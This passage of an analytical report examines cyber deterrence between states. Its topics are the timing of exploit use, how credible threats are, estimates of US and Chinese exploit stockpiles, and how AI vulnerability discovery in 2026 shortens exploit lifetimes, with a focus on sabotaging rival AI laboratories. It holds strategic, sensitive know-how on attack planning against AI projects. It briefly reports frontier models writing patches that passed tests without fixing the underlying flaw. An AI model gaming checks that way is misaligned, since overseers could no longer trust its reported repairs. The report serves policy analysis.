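In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a single holder decides when to use an exploit. The stakes arise by chance, and the rival never changes its behaviour out of fear of the exploit, so the model does not cover a contest of threats. Axelrod and Iliev leave the case of two states that can attack each other to future research.

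Suppose, in the same example, that having the exploit also discourages the rival from attacking, and that this is worth 0.1 to the holder in each year it keeps the exploit unused. The threshold then rises from 0.47 to 0.64, so the holder should save the exploit for a more serious occasion.

However, the rival has to know about the exploit to be deterred by it. In the original example, if the holder proved that the exploit exists and the rival then patched the flaw, the holder would lose the exploit's whole future value, 0.60. The rival would also have less to fear after patching the only exploit it knows about, so the proof is worthwhile only if it persuades the rival that the holder has others.

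An AI race also violates the assumption that the stakes vary at random, because they would probably rise as a rival approached a decisive advance. If the state in the example knew that next year's stakes would be 1, its threshold this year would rise to 0.71. A state with a durable way into a rival's laboratory may therefore wait while the rival trains its early models, and attack only when the advance is near. Escalating step by step, as MAIM recommends, would use up exploits when they were worth least.

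### Can a state simply say that it is strong?

A state might announce that it could retaliate severely, which takes no effort and reveals none of the flaws its exploits rely on. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) studies such claims by adapting the model of Baliga and colleagues to a single attacker. The defender's ability to retaliate is either high or low. Only the defender knows which, and it can claim either. The attacker hears the claim and decides whether to attack. The defender then receives imperfect evidence of whether an attack took place and chooses whether to retaliate.

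Welburn and colleagues prove that the defender cannot always be honest. If the attacker believed every claim of strength, a weak defender would also claim to be strong. Claims can still give the attacker some information if weak defenders bluff only part of the time.

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and is certain that the defender would retaliate. It would lose 20 from retaliation by a strong defender and 2 from retaliation by a weak one. If the attacker thinks there is a 40% chance that the defender is strong, its expected loss is 9.2, so it attacks. Now suppose strong defenders always claim to be strong and weak ones do so half the time. A claim of strength then raises the attacker's estimate to 57% and its expected loss to 12.3, which is enough to deter the attack. If every weak defender made the same claim, the expected loss would return to 9.2, which is too low to deter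 the attack.

A weak defender will sometimes bluff and sometimes admit weakness only if it expects to do equally well either way. Few governments are likely to expect that, so rivals will probably learn less from claims of cyber strength than they would in the model's favourable cases.

In some cases the defender even benefits from signals that encourage attacks. When attacks are more common, the defender is less likely to punish an innocent state, and its signals can draw attacks towards times when it is well prepared. This reasoning is a poor guide to protecting an AI project, where a single successful attack could be very damaging.

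### Proof that does not give the exploit away

States have several ways to make a threat more believable without showing a rival the exploits they would use against it.

The easiest way for a state to support a threat while keeping its exploits secret is to rely on a reputation from past operations. *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* (Libicki, 2018) attributes the American arsenal's impressive reputation to Stuxnet and the secret documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. President Obama added to this reputation in 2015 by telling business leaders that the United States was "still the best at this" and could cause many countries significant problems.

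A missile threatens everything within range, while a state with excellent hackers may have no way into a particular country's systems and cannot know for certain until it tries. Libicki adds that the leaders most in need of deterring tend to be optimists, who can tell themselves that a cyberattack will fail or do little harm. They would find it harder to dismiss an air raid. Boasting about cyberattacks may also suggest that the state has ruled out anything more forceful.

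A state can give others a more concrete idea of its abilities by claiming an operation afterwards. The United States has never taken credit for Stuxnet. Libicki thinks it might have done so if it had wanted the attack to deter others. In 2016, US Cyber Command was looking for "loud" weapons that victims could trace to the American military. According to CyberScoop, Shawn Turskey, who led the work, said that spies never want their targets to identify them, but that sometimes "you actually want the adversary to know".

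Lawfare's *Loud Cyber Weapons* distinguishes attacks that identify the attacker immediately, like a bomb with a flag painted on it, from attacks that the attacker can later prove it carried out. The second kind lets a government see the results before deciding whether to take credit. Either way, the state has to attack somebody and give up its deniability, which sets a precedent and may provoke retaliation. Libicki notes that the United States has endorsed a United Nations norm against attacking critical infrastructure in peacetime, which rules out claiming credit for many of the most impressive attacks.

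A less destructive method is to let the rival find an intruder. *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, a RAND paper by Libicki summarised by ClearanceJobs (2013), discusses breaking into a system and leaving a calling card. According to the paper, a successful demonstration would show that the state has a capability, suggest when the state might use it and indicate that the result would do serious harm. A calling card proves only that the intruder got in, not that the intruder could cause lasting damage, and it prompts the victim to search its systems and close the way in. The victim might also think that an attack is about to begin.

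Even a calling card could delay work at an AI laboratory. The staff would have to check whether the intruder had altered the training data, code or model, and might stop work until they were sure. The laboratory's government could reasonably regard this as sabotage.

A state could also demonstrate the attack on a different target, such as a third country or a replica on a test range. Libicki argues that success against one system proves little about another with different weaknesses. The rival can therefore doubt that the attack would work at home unless the target uses the same software, in which case the rival learns what to patch. Revealing the technology may also help other states copy it, a danger that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) raise in *Correspondence*, in response to Green and Long.

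The most promising answer is to hold many substitutes, so that losing one matters less. If a state has two exploits, each with an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one will work is 75%. If it gives one up to prove its skill, the chance falls to 50%. If a state with ten gives one up, the chance falls only from 99.9% to 99.8%. Green and Long make the same point about replaceable weapons. Smeets quotes a former executive at an American defence contractor who described the job as having "25 zero-days on a USB stick, ready to go".

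Such a stock has been expensive because it takes scarce experts to build and renew. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, expects AI to ease that shortage. But the rival still cannot see how many exploits remain, and one demonstration may lead it to strengthen all its defences. Some access does not depend on software flaws. An attacker skilled at tricking employees into revealing their passwords can soon replace a lost way in, although this ability is also hard to prove in advance.

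Secrecy is less of a problem when a state threatens to punish sabotage than when it threatens to commit it, because it can punish with sanctions or other penalties that everyone knows it has. The Stimson Center (2025) argues that cyber deterrence is mainly a question of political resolve and recommends clearer communication, which is sensible advice for threats to punish. Libicki would reserve threats of cyberattack for aggression through cyberspace, partly because it is easier to judge what response would be proportionate. That also suits retaliation for cyber sabotage. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens cyberattacks against a rival for training an AI, and sanctions alone would not disable the project. If the rival doubts that the exploits will work, the only other way to threaten to disable the project is with missiles.

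### When the target expects sabotage

A reputation for cyber skill can also weaken covert attacks. In the model Vićić and colleagues built to explain Stuxnet, the benefit of making a target doubt itself falls to zero as the target comes to expect sabotage.

The same suspicion harms a state that is not sabotaging anyone. In the earlier example, success was worth 100 to the target, sanctions would cost it 30, and sabotage halved the project's apparent chance of success. The table gives the true chance of success below which the target gives up.

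| Target's estimate of the chance of sabotage | Threshold if sabotage is happening | Threshold if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 30% |
| 10% | 55% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 32% | 16% |
| 100% | 30% | 15% |

At an estimate of 50%, a target that nobody is sabotaging gives up only if its true chance of success is below 20%, whereas it would have given up below 30% if it had never suspected sabotage. It becomes too confident because it wrongly blames hackers for some of its failures. Vićić and colleagues therefore advise states to be very cautious about persuading others that they have capabilities they lack. They also find that a state with real capabilities has a reason to hide them, which may outweigh the deterrent benefit of revealing them.

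Any strategy of sabotaging AI training faces a conflict. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on rivals believing that sabotage is likely, but sabotage meant to make a laboratory doubt its own work depends on them thinking it unlikely. If a government makes a convincing threat but never acts on it, its rivals' laboratories may even continue with projects they would otherwise have abandoned, because they could blame poor results on sabotage.

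Making a target doubt itself would probably work less well against an AI company than it did against Iran's centrifuge program. In the model, the target gives up only if doing so saves it something, such as the cost of sanctions. An AI company would save money by abandoning a disappointing project, but it could spend that money on another approach. It can also see what its competitors' systems can do, so a few bad training runs are unlikely to convince it that success is impossible.

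## How could a state's stock of exploits be counted?

A state with plenty of spare exploits loses little by revealing one, so a rival judging its threats would want to know how many it holds. No government publishes that number, so outsiders have to estimate it from what a state spends and discloses, how long exploits last, and which ones leak or turn up in attacks. Most of the evidence concerns the United States, which has released more about its holdings than any other country.

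### How the United States decides what to keep

An agency that discovers a vulnerability in common software can tell the maker, whose patch will protect everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying or sabotage. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a review that weighs the competing interests ("equities") of its agencies. Healey (2016) explains that earlier governments needed no such review because the Soviet Union used its own communications technology, so keeping a flaw in it secret put no American company at risk. Rivals now use much of the same software, so a secret flaw can leave American companies exposed too.

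The government adopted the process in 2010, but the National Security Agency (NSA), its main electronic spying agency, kept making its own decisions. In 2014, President Obama made disclosure the default and gave the final say to a board under the White House. The board's members come from agencies that mainly attack, such as the CIA, and agencies that mainly defend, such as the Department of Homeland Security.

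An agency submits each new vulnerability with a recommendation, and the other agencies have five days to say how disclosing or keeping it would affect them. If they disagree, the board votes. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out. If the board keeps the vulnerability, it reconsiders the decision every year, or within a day of learning that criminals or foreign states are exploiting the flaw. These details come from Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

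Michael Daniel, who chaired the board under Obama, published nine questions it considers. They include how much critical infrastructure relies on the affected product, how badly the government needs the intelligence, and how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for weighing such risks. Even Microsoft often cannot tell how many medical devices or banking machines contain its code.

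Some vulnerabilities never reach the board, because agencies need not submit those they buy under a non-disclosure agreement or receive from a foreign government under a similar arrangement. In 2016, the FBI paid for a tool that unlocked an iPhone but did not learn how the tool worked, and then argued that there was nothing to review. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that the process must change because AI will soon produce far more vulnerabilities.

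### An estimate from a budget

Healey's estimate combines two figures under different assumptions about prices. The first is the $25.1 million that the NSA set aside for "additional covert purchases of software vulnerabilities" in its 2013 budget, which Edward Snowden leaked. The second is the share of vulnerabilities that the NSA says it has historically disclosed, which is 91% of those it reviewed in products that Americans make or use.

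| Step | Simple scenario | More realistic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| What the NSA buys in a year | 250 vulnerabilities at $100,000 each | 12 critical ones at $1 million, 32 major ones at $250,000, and 8 in foreign or military systems at $500,000 to $1 million |
| Number to which the 91% applies | 250 | 44 |
| Bought and kept | About 25 | About 5 |
| Kept by the whole government | About 75 | About 15 |
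| Upper limit, if the estimate is three times too low | About 225 | About 45 |

Nine per cent of 250 is 22.5 and nine per cent of 44 is about 4, so Healey rounds up. To estimate the total for the whole government, Healey triples the number the NSA buys and keeps, assuming that the NSA finds about as many itself and that other agencies buy about as many again.

The weakest step is applying the 91% disclosure rate to purchases. In the more realistic scenario, this would mean that the NSA spends $20 million on 44 vulnerabilities and then discloses 40 of them. An agency that buys vulnerabilities covertly probably wants to use them. If the NSA kept all 44, the other agencies together kept another 44, and the NSA also kept five of its own discoveries, the total would be 93 a year instead of 15. But the 9% that the NSA did not disclose includes some flaws that the makers fixed first, so it kept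 less than 9%.

For the years after 2014, Healey relies on a news report that the White House had reviewed about 100 vulnerabilities in one year and kept only about two for offensive use. A former official who had worked on these reviews later cited the same figure in articles that the White House had almost certainly checked. Healey concludes with high confidence that the government was now keeping fewer than ten a year.

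Healey estimates with moderate confidence that the total arsenal is in the dozens, and finds it hard to reach a figure much above 50 or 60. The estimate accounts for at least 15 years of collecting, but also for heavy losses. Healey assumes that the government uses up about half its stock each year, that makers or other attackers find another quarter, and that an unused vulnerability has a half-life of about 12 months. As a rough check, an NSA catalogue of hacking tools that leaked in 2013 listed only 50.

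The estimate leaves out military systems, products that Americans and their allies do not use, and exploits for flaws that are already public. These exclusions make sense in a debate about the safety of American software, but they matter greatly for deterrence. A flaw in a Chinese-made firewall or a Russian air defence system endangers few Americans, so the government has little reason to disclose it, and a threat against China or Russia may require such a flaw. In Healey's more realistic scenario, the NSA buys eight such flaws a year and keeps only about five others.

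### What the official figures add

The government published its first official count years later. In fiscal year 2023, it disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to makers or the public, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new, and 10 were vulnerabilities it had kept in earlier years and then reconsidered. The government does not know how many the makers have since patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

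The appendix does not give the number kept. According to the copy of the statute on Congress.wiki, the law requires the public part of the annual report to cover only disclosures and known patches. If the board still disclosed 91% of new submissions, it reviewed about 32 to reach 29 disclosures and kept three. If it disclosed half, it kept 29. The official figure is therefore compatible with Healey's estimate but does little to test it.

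The ten reconsidered vulnerabilities are more informative because they show that the government had held at least ten others before 2023. If the board kept two a year, it would have taken five years to accumulate ten. Either it kept more than two in some years, or it released much of an old stock at once.

Past figures may also be a poor guide to the present because, apart from the duty to report to Congress, the process is a policy that a president can change without new legislation. Healey told Zero Day that the Trump administration could easily reverse the default so that agencies would keep vulnerabilities unless they had a reason to disclose them.

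### How long vulnerabilities stay secret

The best evidence on lifetimes comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of 207 exploits. A private research group, given the pseudonym BUSBY, built the exploits for its customers between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying vulnerabilities had since become public.

Many of the vulnerabilities were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only the completed lifetimes would have underestimated the average. Ablon and Bogart instead fitted a survival curve, as medical researchers do when some patients outlive a trial. They estimated an average life of 6.9 years from discovery, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. They found no type of vulnerability that reliably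 lasted longer than the others.

For a state that wants to keep exploits ready, 6.9 years is probably too optimistic. The calculation left out 21 exploits that had stopped working on current software because the maker rewrote the code without noticing the flaw, even though researchers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working this way. The exploits that BUSBY built on purchased vulnerabilities also fared worse, with seven of the nine becoming public after an average of 1.4 years.

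The study also estimated the rediscovery rate, the share of one party's secret vulnerabilities that others find independently in a given period. Outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the stock in a typical year, less than 1% over 90 days, and 40% over the whole 14 years. A steady loss of 5.7% a year would imply an average life of more than 17 years. The study's average life differs because the 5.7% is the median of yearly shares that varied widely, and because Ablon and Bogart took those shares from a larger pool that included the exploits they had left out of the lifetime calculation.

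Replacing a lost exploit can be quick. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit once it had found a suitable vulnerability, though a few exploits took more than a year. One person working steadily at the median pace could finish about 16 a year. Finding a vulnerability generally takes longer than building the exploit, so it is more likely to limit the size of a stock.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found much higher rediscovery rates in *Taking Stock*. Of 2,679 serious vulnerabilities in four widely used products, 12.7% had at least two independent discoverers. The rate was 3.5% for OpenSSL (a library that encrypts internet traffic), 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

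These figures are revised, because the original version counted some automatic reports from Google's testing software, and several reports from the same person, as rediscoveries. The correction lowered the rate for Chrome but didn't change the overall conclusion. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier, two of the researchers, also withdrew a claim about how many of the NSA's vulnerabilities others would find, because nobody outside government knows whether the NSA's vulnerabilities resemble those in their data.

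### Why the rates differ

The two studies looked at different flaws, found by different people. Skilled specialists had found BUSBY's vulnerabilities, which were good enough to build working exploits on. Herr and colleagues studied every flaw that the makers rated as serious, including some that may not be exploitable. Many researchers hunt for these flaws in popular products, often with the same automated tools and in the hope of a reward, so easy finds are more common in the sample. Data from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, fit this explanation, because its researchers rediscovered the most severe flaws 17% of the time and the next most severe 28%.

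The studies also measured over different periods. Herr and colleagues could observe rediscoveries only between a flaw's first report and its public announcement, since people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public. This makes their figures too low in some cases. Two teams independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. Herr and colleagues still consider the gap between the studies striking and doubt that the true rate is below 1% in the first 90 days.

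Neither study measured quite the right thing for deterrence. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that RAND compared a private stock with what became public, whereas the important question is how often a rival's secret agencies find the same flaws. That rate could be lower than RAND's figure, since American and foreign agencies may be searching different products, or higher, since they may use similar methods. A rival that found the same flaw might also protect its own machines quietly and leave everyone else's exposed. The exploit would then be useless against that rival, and neither study would have recorded this.

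### From yearly inflow to a stock

If a state adds exploits at a steady rate and loses them at a steady rate, its stock settles at

stock = yearly inflow × average life

A state that keeps ten new exploits a year will eventually have about 69 if they last 6.9 years on average, but only 20 if they last two. To maintain a stock of 60, it would need about nine new exploits a year in the first case and 30 in the second. The stock takes time to build up, so a state that has just begun collecting will have fewer.

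The equation shows how much Healey's estimate depends on short lifetimes. A half-life of 12 months means an average life of about 1.4 years. If the government had kept 40 a year until 2014, its stock would have settled at about 58. If it had then kept only five a year, the stock would have fallen to about 20 by 2016. With an average life of 6.9 years, the stock would have reached about 245 after 15 years of keeping 40 a year, and the same cut would have left about 190 in 2016.

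The estimated stock is the number of exploits gained each year multiplied by how long they last, so uncertainty about the two compounds. Two a year that last 1.4 years give a stock of about three, while 75 a year that last 6.9 years give more than 500. Better data on either quantity would narrow the range, but using exploits also shortens their lives, and only the state knows how often it uses them.

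### Estimating the hidden pool

Overlap between two stocks can reveal something about the number of vulnerabilities that exist. Biologists use the same idea to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A small number of marked fish suggests a large lake. For vulnerabilities, the formula is

*N* = (*a* × *b*) / *c*

where *a* and *b* are the sizes of the two states' stocks, *c* is the number they have in common, and *N* is the total number available to find. If each state holds 60 and they share 3, the total is 60 × 60 / 3 = 1,200. The result is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. One shared vulnerability would imply a total of 3,600, and six would imply 600.

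The formula assumes that every vulnerability is equally easy to find and that the states search independently. Suppose there are 100 easy flaws, of which each state finds 15%, and 4,500 hard ones, of which each finds 1%. Each state still holds 60, and they still share about three, most of them easy. The formula would again give a total of roughly 1,200 or 1,300, when the true number is 4,600. If the states search different products, the formula can instead overestimate the total, because a small overlap then reflects their choice of targets more than the number of flaws.

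On the same figures, a state would do little to disarm its rival by disclosing its own vulnerabilities. If it disclosed all 60, the rival would lose the three they had in common, or 5% of its stock. To remove half of the rival's stock, it would have to find and disclose about 600 of the 1,200. The political scientist Joseph Nye suggested in 2015 that a unilateral American policy of disclosure could also disarm other countries and criminals, but that would require a much larger overlap. Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, two critics of the equities process whom Healey quotes, saw no clear evidence that Russian and Chinese zero-days overlap with American ones.

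Disclosure can still be worthwhile for other reasons. It protects the public from the rivals and criminals who do find the same flaw, and it prevents anyone from stealing an exploit and using it against the country that built it.

### Leaks, attacks and prices

Leaks give the most direct view of a state's arsenal. In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers published files from 2013 containing 15 exploits that almost certainly came from the NSA, including several zero-days in security products made by American companies. Healey reasoned that even if the two confirmed zero-days were only 2% of the total, the NSA would have about 100, far fewer than the thousands some people feared. But the cache mostly concerned firewalls, and nobody knows what share of the NSA's arsenal it represented.

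A later leak from the same group was much more damaging. It included EternalBlue, a set of tools that exploited a flaw in Windows. North Korea and then Russia reused it in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, which cost governments and companies billions of dollars. Gaudion (2024), in *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile*, notes that the United States has never officially acknowledged the tools, although Microsoft and others have traced them to the NSA. A count of one state's exploits can therefore go out of date quickly when another state's tools leak.

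Leaks also provide limited evidence of how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found one of five serious vulnerabilities in a Shadow Brokers release, a rate of 20%. But with a sample of five, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

Defenders can also count the zero-days they catch attackers using. Google counted 98 in 2023 and 75 in 2024, according to The Record's *Google: 75 Zero-Days Seen in 2024*, and 90 in 2025. These totals include the work of criminals and commercial spyware companies as well as states. They also depend on how a zero-day is defined. Google counts vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of Over 700 Vulnerabilities Came to Light in 2024* (2025) reports that the security firm VulnCheck found 768 vulnerabilities first reported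 as exploited in 2024, and that attackers had used 23.6% of them on or before the day they became public. That is about 181, more than twice Google's count for that year.

To estimate a state's stock from its observed attacks, an analyst has to guess what share of its exploits the state uses each year and what share of those defenders detect. Ten zero-days caught in a year would imply a stock of 100 if the state uses a fifth of its stock annually and defenders detect half of what it uses. The stock would be 400 if the state uses a tenth and defenders detect a quarter. Healey argued that if the major powers each kept dozens or hundreds of zero-days a year, defenders would catch far more than the 50 or so they found in 2015. His argument is reasonable for exploits meant for spying, which a state uses regularly, but weaker for those saved for a war, because in Axelrod and Iliev's model states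 hold back their best exploits until the stakes are high.

Prices indicate which targets are hard to break into. In 2015, the broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to hack an iPhone remotely. By 2024, another broker, Crowdfense, was offering $5 million to $7 million. The increase suggests that such exploits have become scarcer, though more buyers would also push prices up. Ablon and Bogart found that labour accounts for little of the price. Buyers usually demand exclusive rights, but one research team complained that brokers had resold its exploits to several customers. Adding up national stocks may therefore count some exploits twice, and one patch could remove the same exploit from several arsenals.

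The market also gives a rough check on Healey's figures for purchases. BUSBY produced about 15 exploits a year, and Ablon and Bogart report that about two dozen companies sold to the United States or its allies. If each had matched BUSBY's output, together they would have made about 360 a year. One research team estimated that it sold half of its exploits; at that rate, the companies would have sold about 180 a year. Many of them were probably smaller than BUSBY, and several governments shared their output. Even so, Healey's lower estimate of 15 kept a year before 2014 seems too low.

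### China's supply of vulnerabilities

China publishes no figures comparable to the American disclosures, but its laws give some idea of its supply of vulnerabilities. Since September 2021, companies have had to report vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. The ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The state can therefore see what companies and independent researchers find, whereas the American process covers only vulnerabilities the government itself finds or acquires.

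The rule probably gives China a large inflow of vulnerabilities, but they are short-lived because the maker is already working on a patch. Gaudion quotes Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, who studied the Chinese system in 2023 and compared vulnerabilities to "raspberries—they go bad fast". If 1,000 usable flaws arrived each year and each remained unpatched for a month, the stock equation would give about 83 at any moment. That stock would be valuable for spying, where any way in may be useful, but a state making a threat needs exploits that will still work months or years later.

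China also draws on hacking contests and private contractors. In November 2018, a researcher won a prize for hacking an iPhone at the Tianfu Cup, a contest in Chengdu. Attackers then used the method to spy on Uyghurs, a persecuted minority in China, before Apple patched it in January 2019. Files leaked in 2024 showed that the contractor I-Soon sold hacking services to the police and intelligence agencies. This evidence shows that China has many suppliers, but not how many of their exploits the state keeps or for how long.

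### National rankings

Several organisations rank countries by overall power in cyberspace. Harvard's Belfer Center scores 30 countries on goals and capabilities, using public information such as government strategies, the strength of the technology industry and known attacks. The International Institute for Strategic Studies assessed 15 countries in 2021 and placed only the United States in its top tier.

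These rankings are better at measuring a country's resources than its stock of exploits. The Belfer Center's 2020 index left Israel out of the top ten and included Canada and Japan, though few experts would expect either to be better at sabotage than Israel, one of the presumed creators of Stuxnet. Countries also score higher on the index for good defences, surveillance and influence over international standards, which may make a country powerful without helping it to damage a rival's AI laboratory. A high rank is still some evidence that a country could replace the exploits it loses, because replacing them takes skilled people and money.

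### Why a count does not measure deterrent power

A large stock may contain few exploits that a state can use against a particular target. Suppose a state holds 60 exploits, six of which affect software that a rival's AI laboratory runs, and it can reach the right machines with only two of those. If each exploit has a 50% chance of working, as in the earlier example, the state has a 75% chance of success. Another state might hold only 20 exploits but have built eight of them for this laboratory. If it can reach the right machines with four of those, it has a 94% chance of success.

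A count of exploits leaves out their payloads. One exploit with a well-designed payload could do more harm than 50 that only allow spying. Counts of zero-days also omit stolen passwords, bribed employees and known flaws that the target has not patched, any of which might get an attacker in.

The rival cannot see the stock either, so deterrence depends on its estimate of the stock's size. The calculations above give a range for the American stock of three to more than 500 exploits. A cautious government would plan for the high end, while a leader determined to win an AI race could find reasons to believe the low end. Even with an exact published number, the rival would still not know how many of the exploits could reach its own systems.

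## What changes when AI finds vulnerabilities in bulk?

The evidence on national stocks of exploits comes from years when finding a good vulnerability took scarce experts weeks or months. In 2026, AI models began to find thousands of vulnerabilities. An exploit that a state has saved for years is now more likely to stop working, but a state that can use these models can also replace it sooner.

### What AI systems have found

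On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it did not plan to release publicly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. One flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

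Anthropic gave the model to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix their flaws before attackers had similar tools. The effort, called Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million of free use. By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*. Even if they had used all the free credit by then, each find would have cost about $10,000 in computing, a tenth of the lowest price Healey assumed the NSA paid for a vulnerability. This comparison makes AI look somewhat cheaper than it is, because it leaves out the cost of the partners' staff and because many of the finds would not make a usable exploit.

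Results from the Firefox browser show how quickly the models improved. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that an earlier Anthropic model had found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them high severity. In April, Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) called the number extraordinary. But many of the flaws were probably minor. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that Mozilla's official notice credited Claude with only three of the 40 or so numbered vulnerabilities, though Mozilla often groups several flaws under one number.

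Attackers use AI too. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many victims at once to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Google warned the maker and may have prevented the attack. It inferred the use of AI from the code's textbook-like explanations and invented severity score. The exploit required a valid password, so it was far from a strategic weapon. *Google a repéré des pirates qui laissent l’IA trouver et exploiter* (Loupia, 2026) reports that by November Google had found hackers who left the whole job to AI, from finding flaws in websites to attacking them. They were mainly interested in French media and education sites.

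The leading companies now restrict who can use their models to find vulnerabilities. In October, Anthropic launched a three-tier access programme for security professionals. In November, it released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone, with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, and offered the same underlying model under the name Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply and qualify. OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. These limits may slow the spread of this ability, but they do not bind a government that trains its own models, and the April breach of Mythos Preview shows that such limits can fail.

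### Finding is faster than fixing

By mid-November, organisations that register vulnerabilities had recorded more than 100,000 in 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025. The figure comes from the security firm VulnCheck, cited in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). VulnCheck says researchers found most of these vulnerabilities with the help of AI. In September, experts were still projecting about 96,000 for the whole year, according to The Record.

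VulnCheck also found that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Because the total has doubled, attackers now exploit about twice as many as before. Google, which counts far fewer cases, found 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

Anthropic's own record shows where repair falls behind. Its researchers also use the models on open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. The table's May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and VulnCheck, and its later count is the one Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November.

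| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Some critics use a lower figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, less than 0.6% of everything found. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, compares those 217 with 4,866 flaws that maintainers have heard about but not marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that 217 flaws have the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while maintainers have released fixes for 629, whether or not they replied to the report. The higher number better indicates how many exploits would have stopped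 working. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, so it has some interest in the argument. But even on Anthropic's figures, seven out of eight reported flaws remain open.

People are the bottleneck at two stages, first in checking that the AI's finds are real and then in handling the reports sent to maintainers. In October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It has since sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, so the maintainers have to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed or published by early November, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Since late October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity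 vulnerabilities to be filed publicly, where attackers can also read them.

Careful checking before reporting seems to help. KIberblick, which runs its own AI search, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 vulnerabilities it found. But a project that small can give each report far more attention than Anthropic can give each of 38,000.

Large companies are fixing their own products much faster. Oracle corrected 1,449 vulnerabilities in July 2026, compared with 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft disclosed 642, nearly five times as many as in July 2025 (Olivier, 2026, *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier*). Outsiders cannot see the flaws that Glasswing partners find and quietly repair.

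AI can write patches as well as find flaws, but not yet reliably enough to remove the bottleneck. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely. They often blocked one way of exploiting it and left others open, or passed the tests without removing the cause. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, and newer models have since appeared.

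### Old exploits lose value as reserves

When many organisations search the same software with similar AI models, they are more likely to find the same flaws, including ones that a state has kept secret. VulnCheck says, for example, that the security company AISLE found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and provided a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in early September to about 1,670 in early November, when they made up more than a fifth of the entries. VulnCheck thinks the number rose because others found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. Record-keeping may explain part of the jump, since Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches. Nobody has shown that the duplicates resemble the flaws intelligence agencies keep secret.

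Axelrod and Iliev's timing model gives an idea of what a shorter life would do. In the earlier example, an unused exploit had a 90% chance of lasting another year, and the state used it when the stakes exceeded about 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose AI cuts its persistence from 0.9 to 0.5 and nothing else changes. The two equations become

*T* = 0.27*V*

*V* = (1 − *T*²)/2 + 0.18(1 − *T*)*V* + 0.45*TV*

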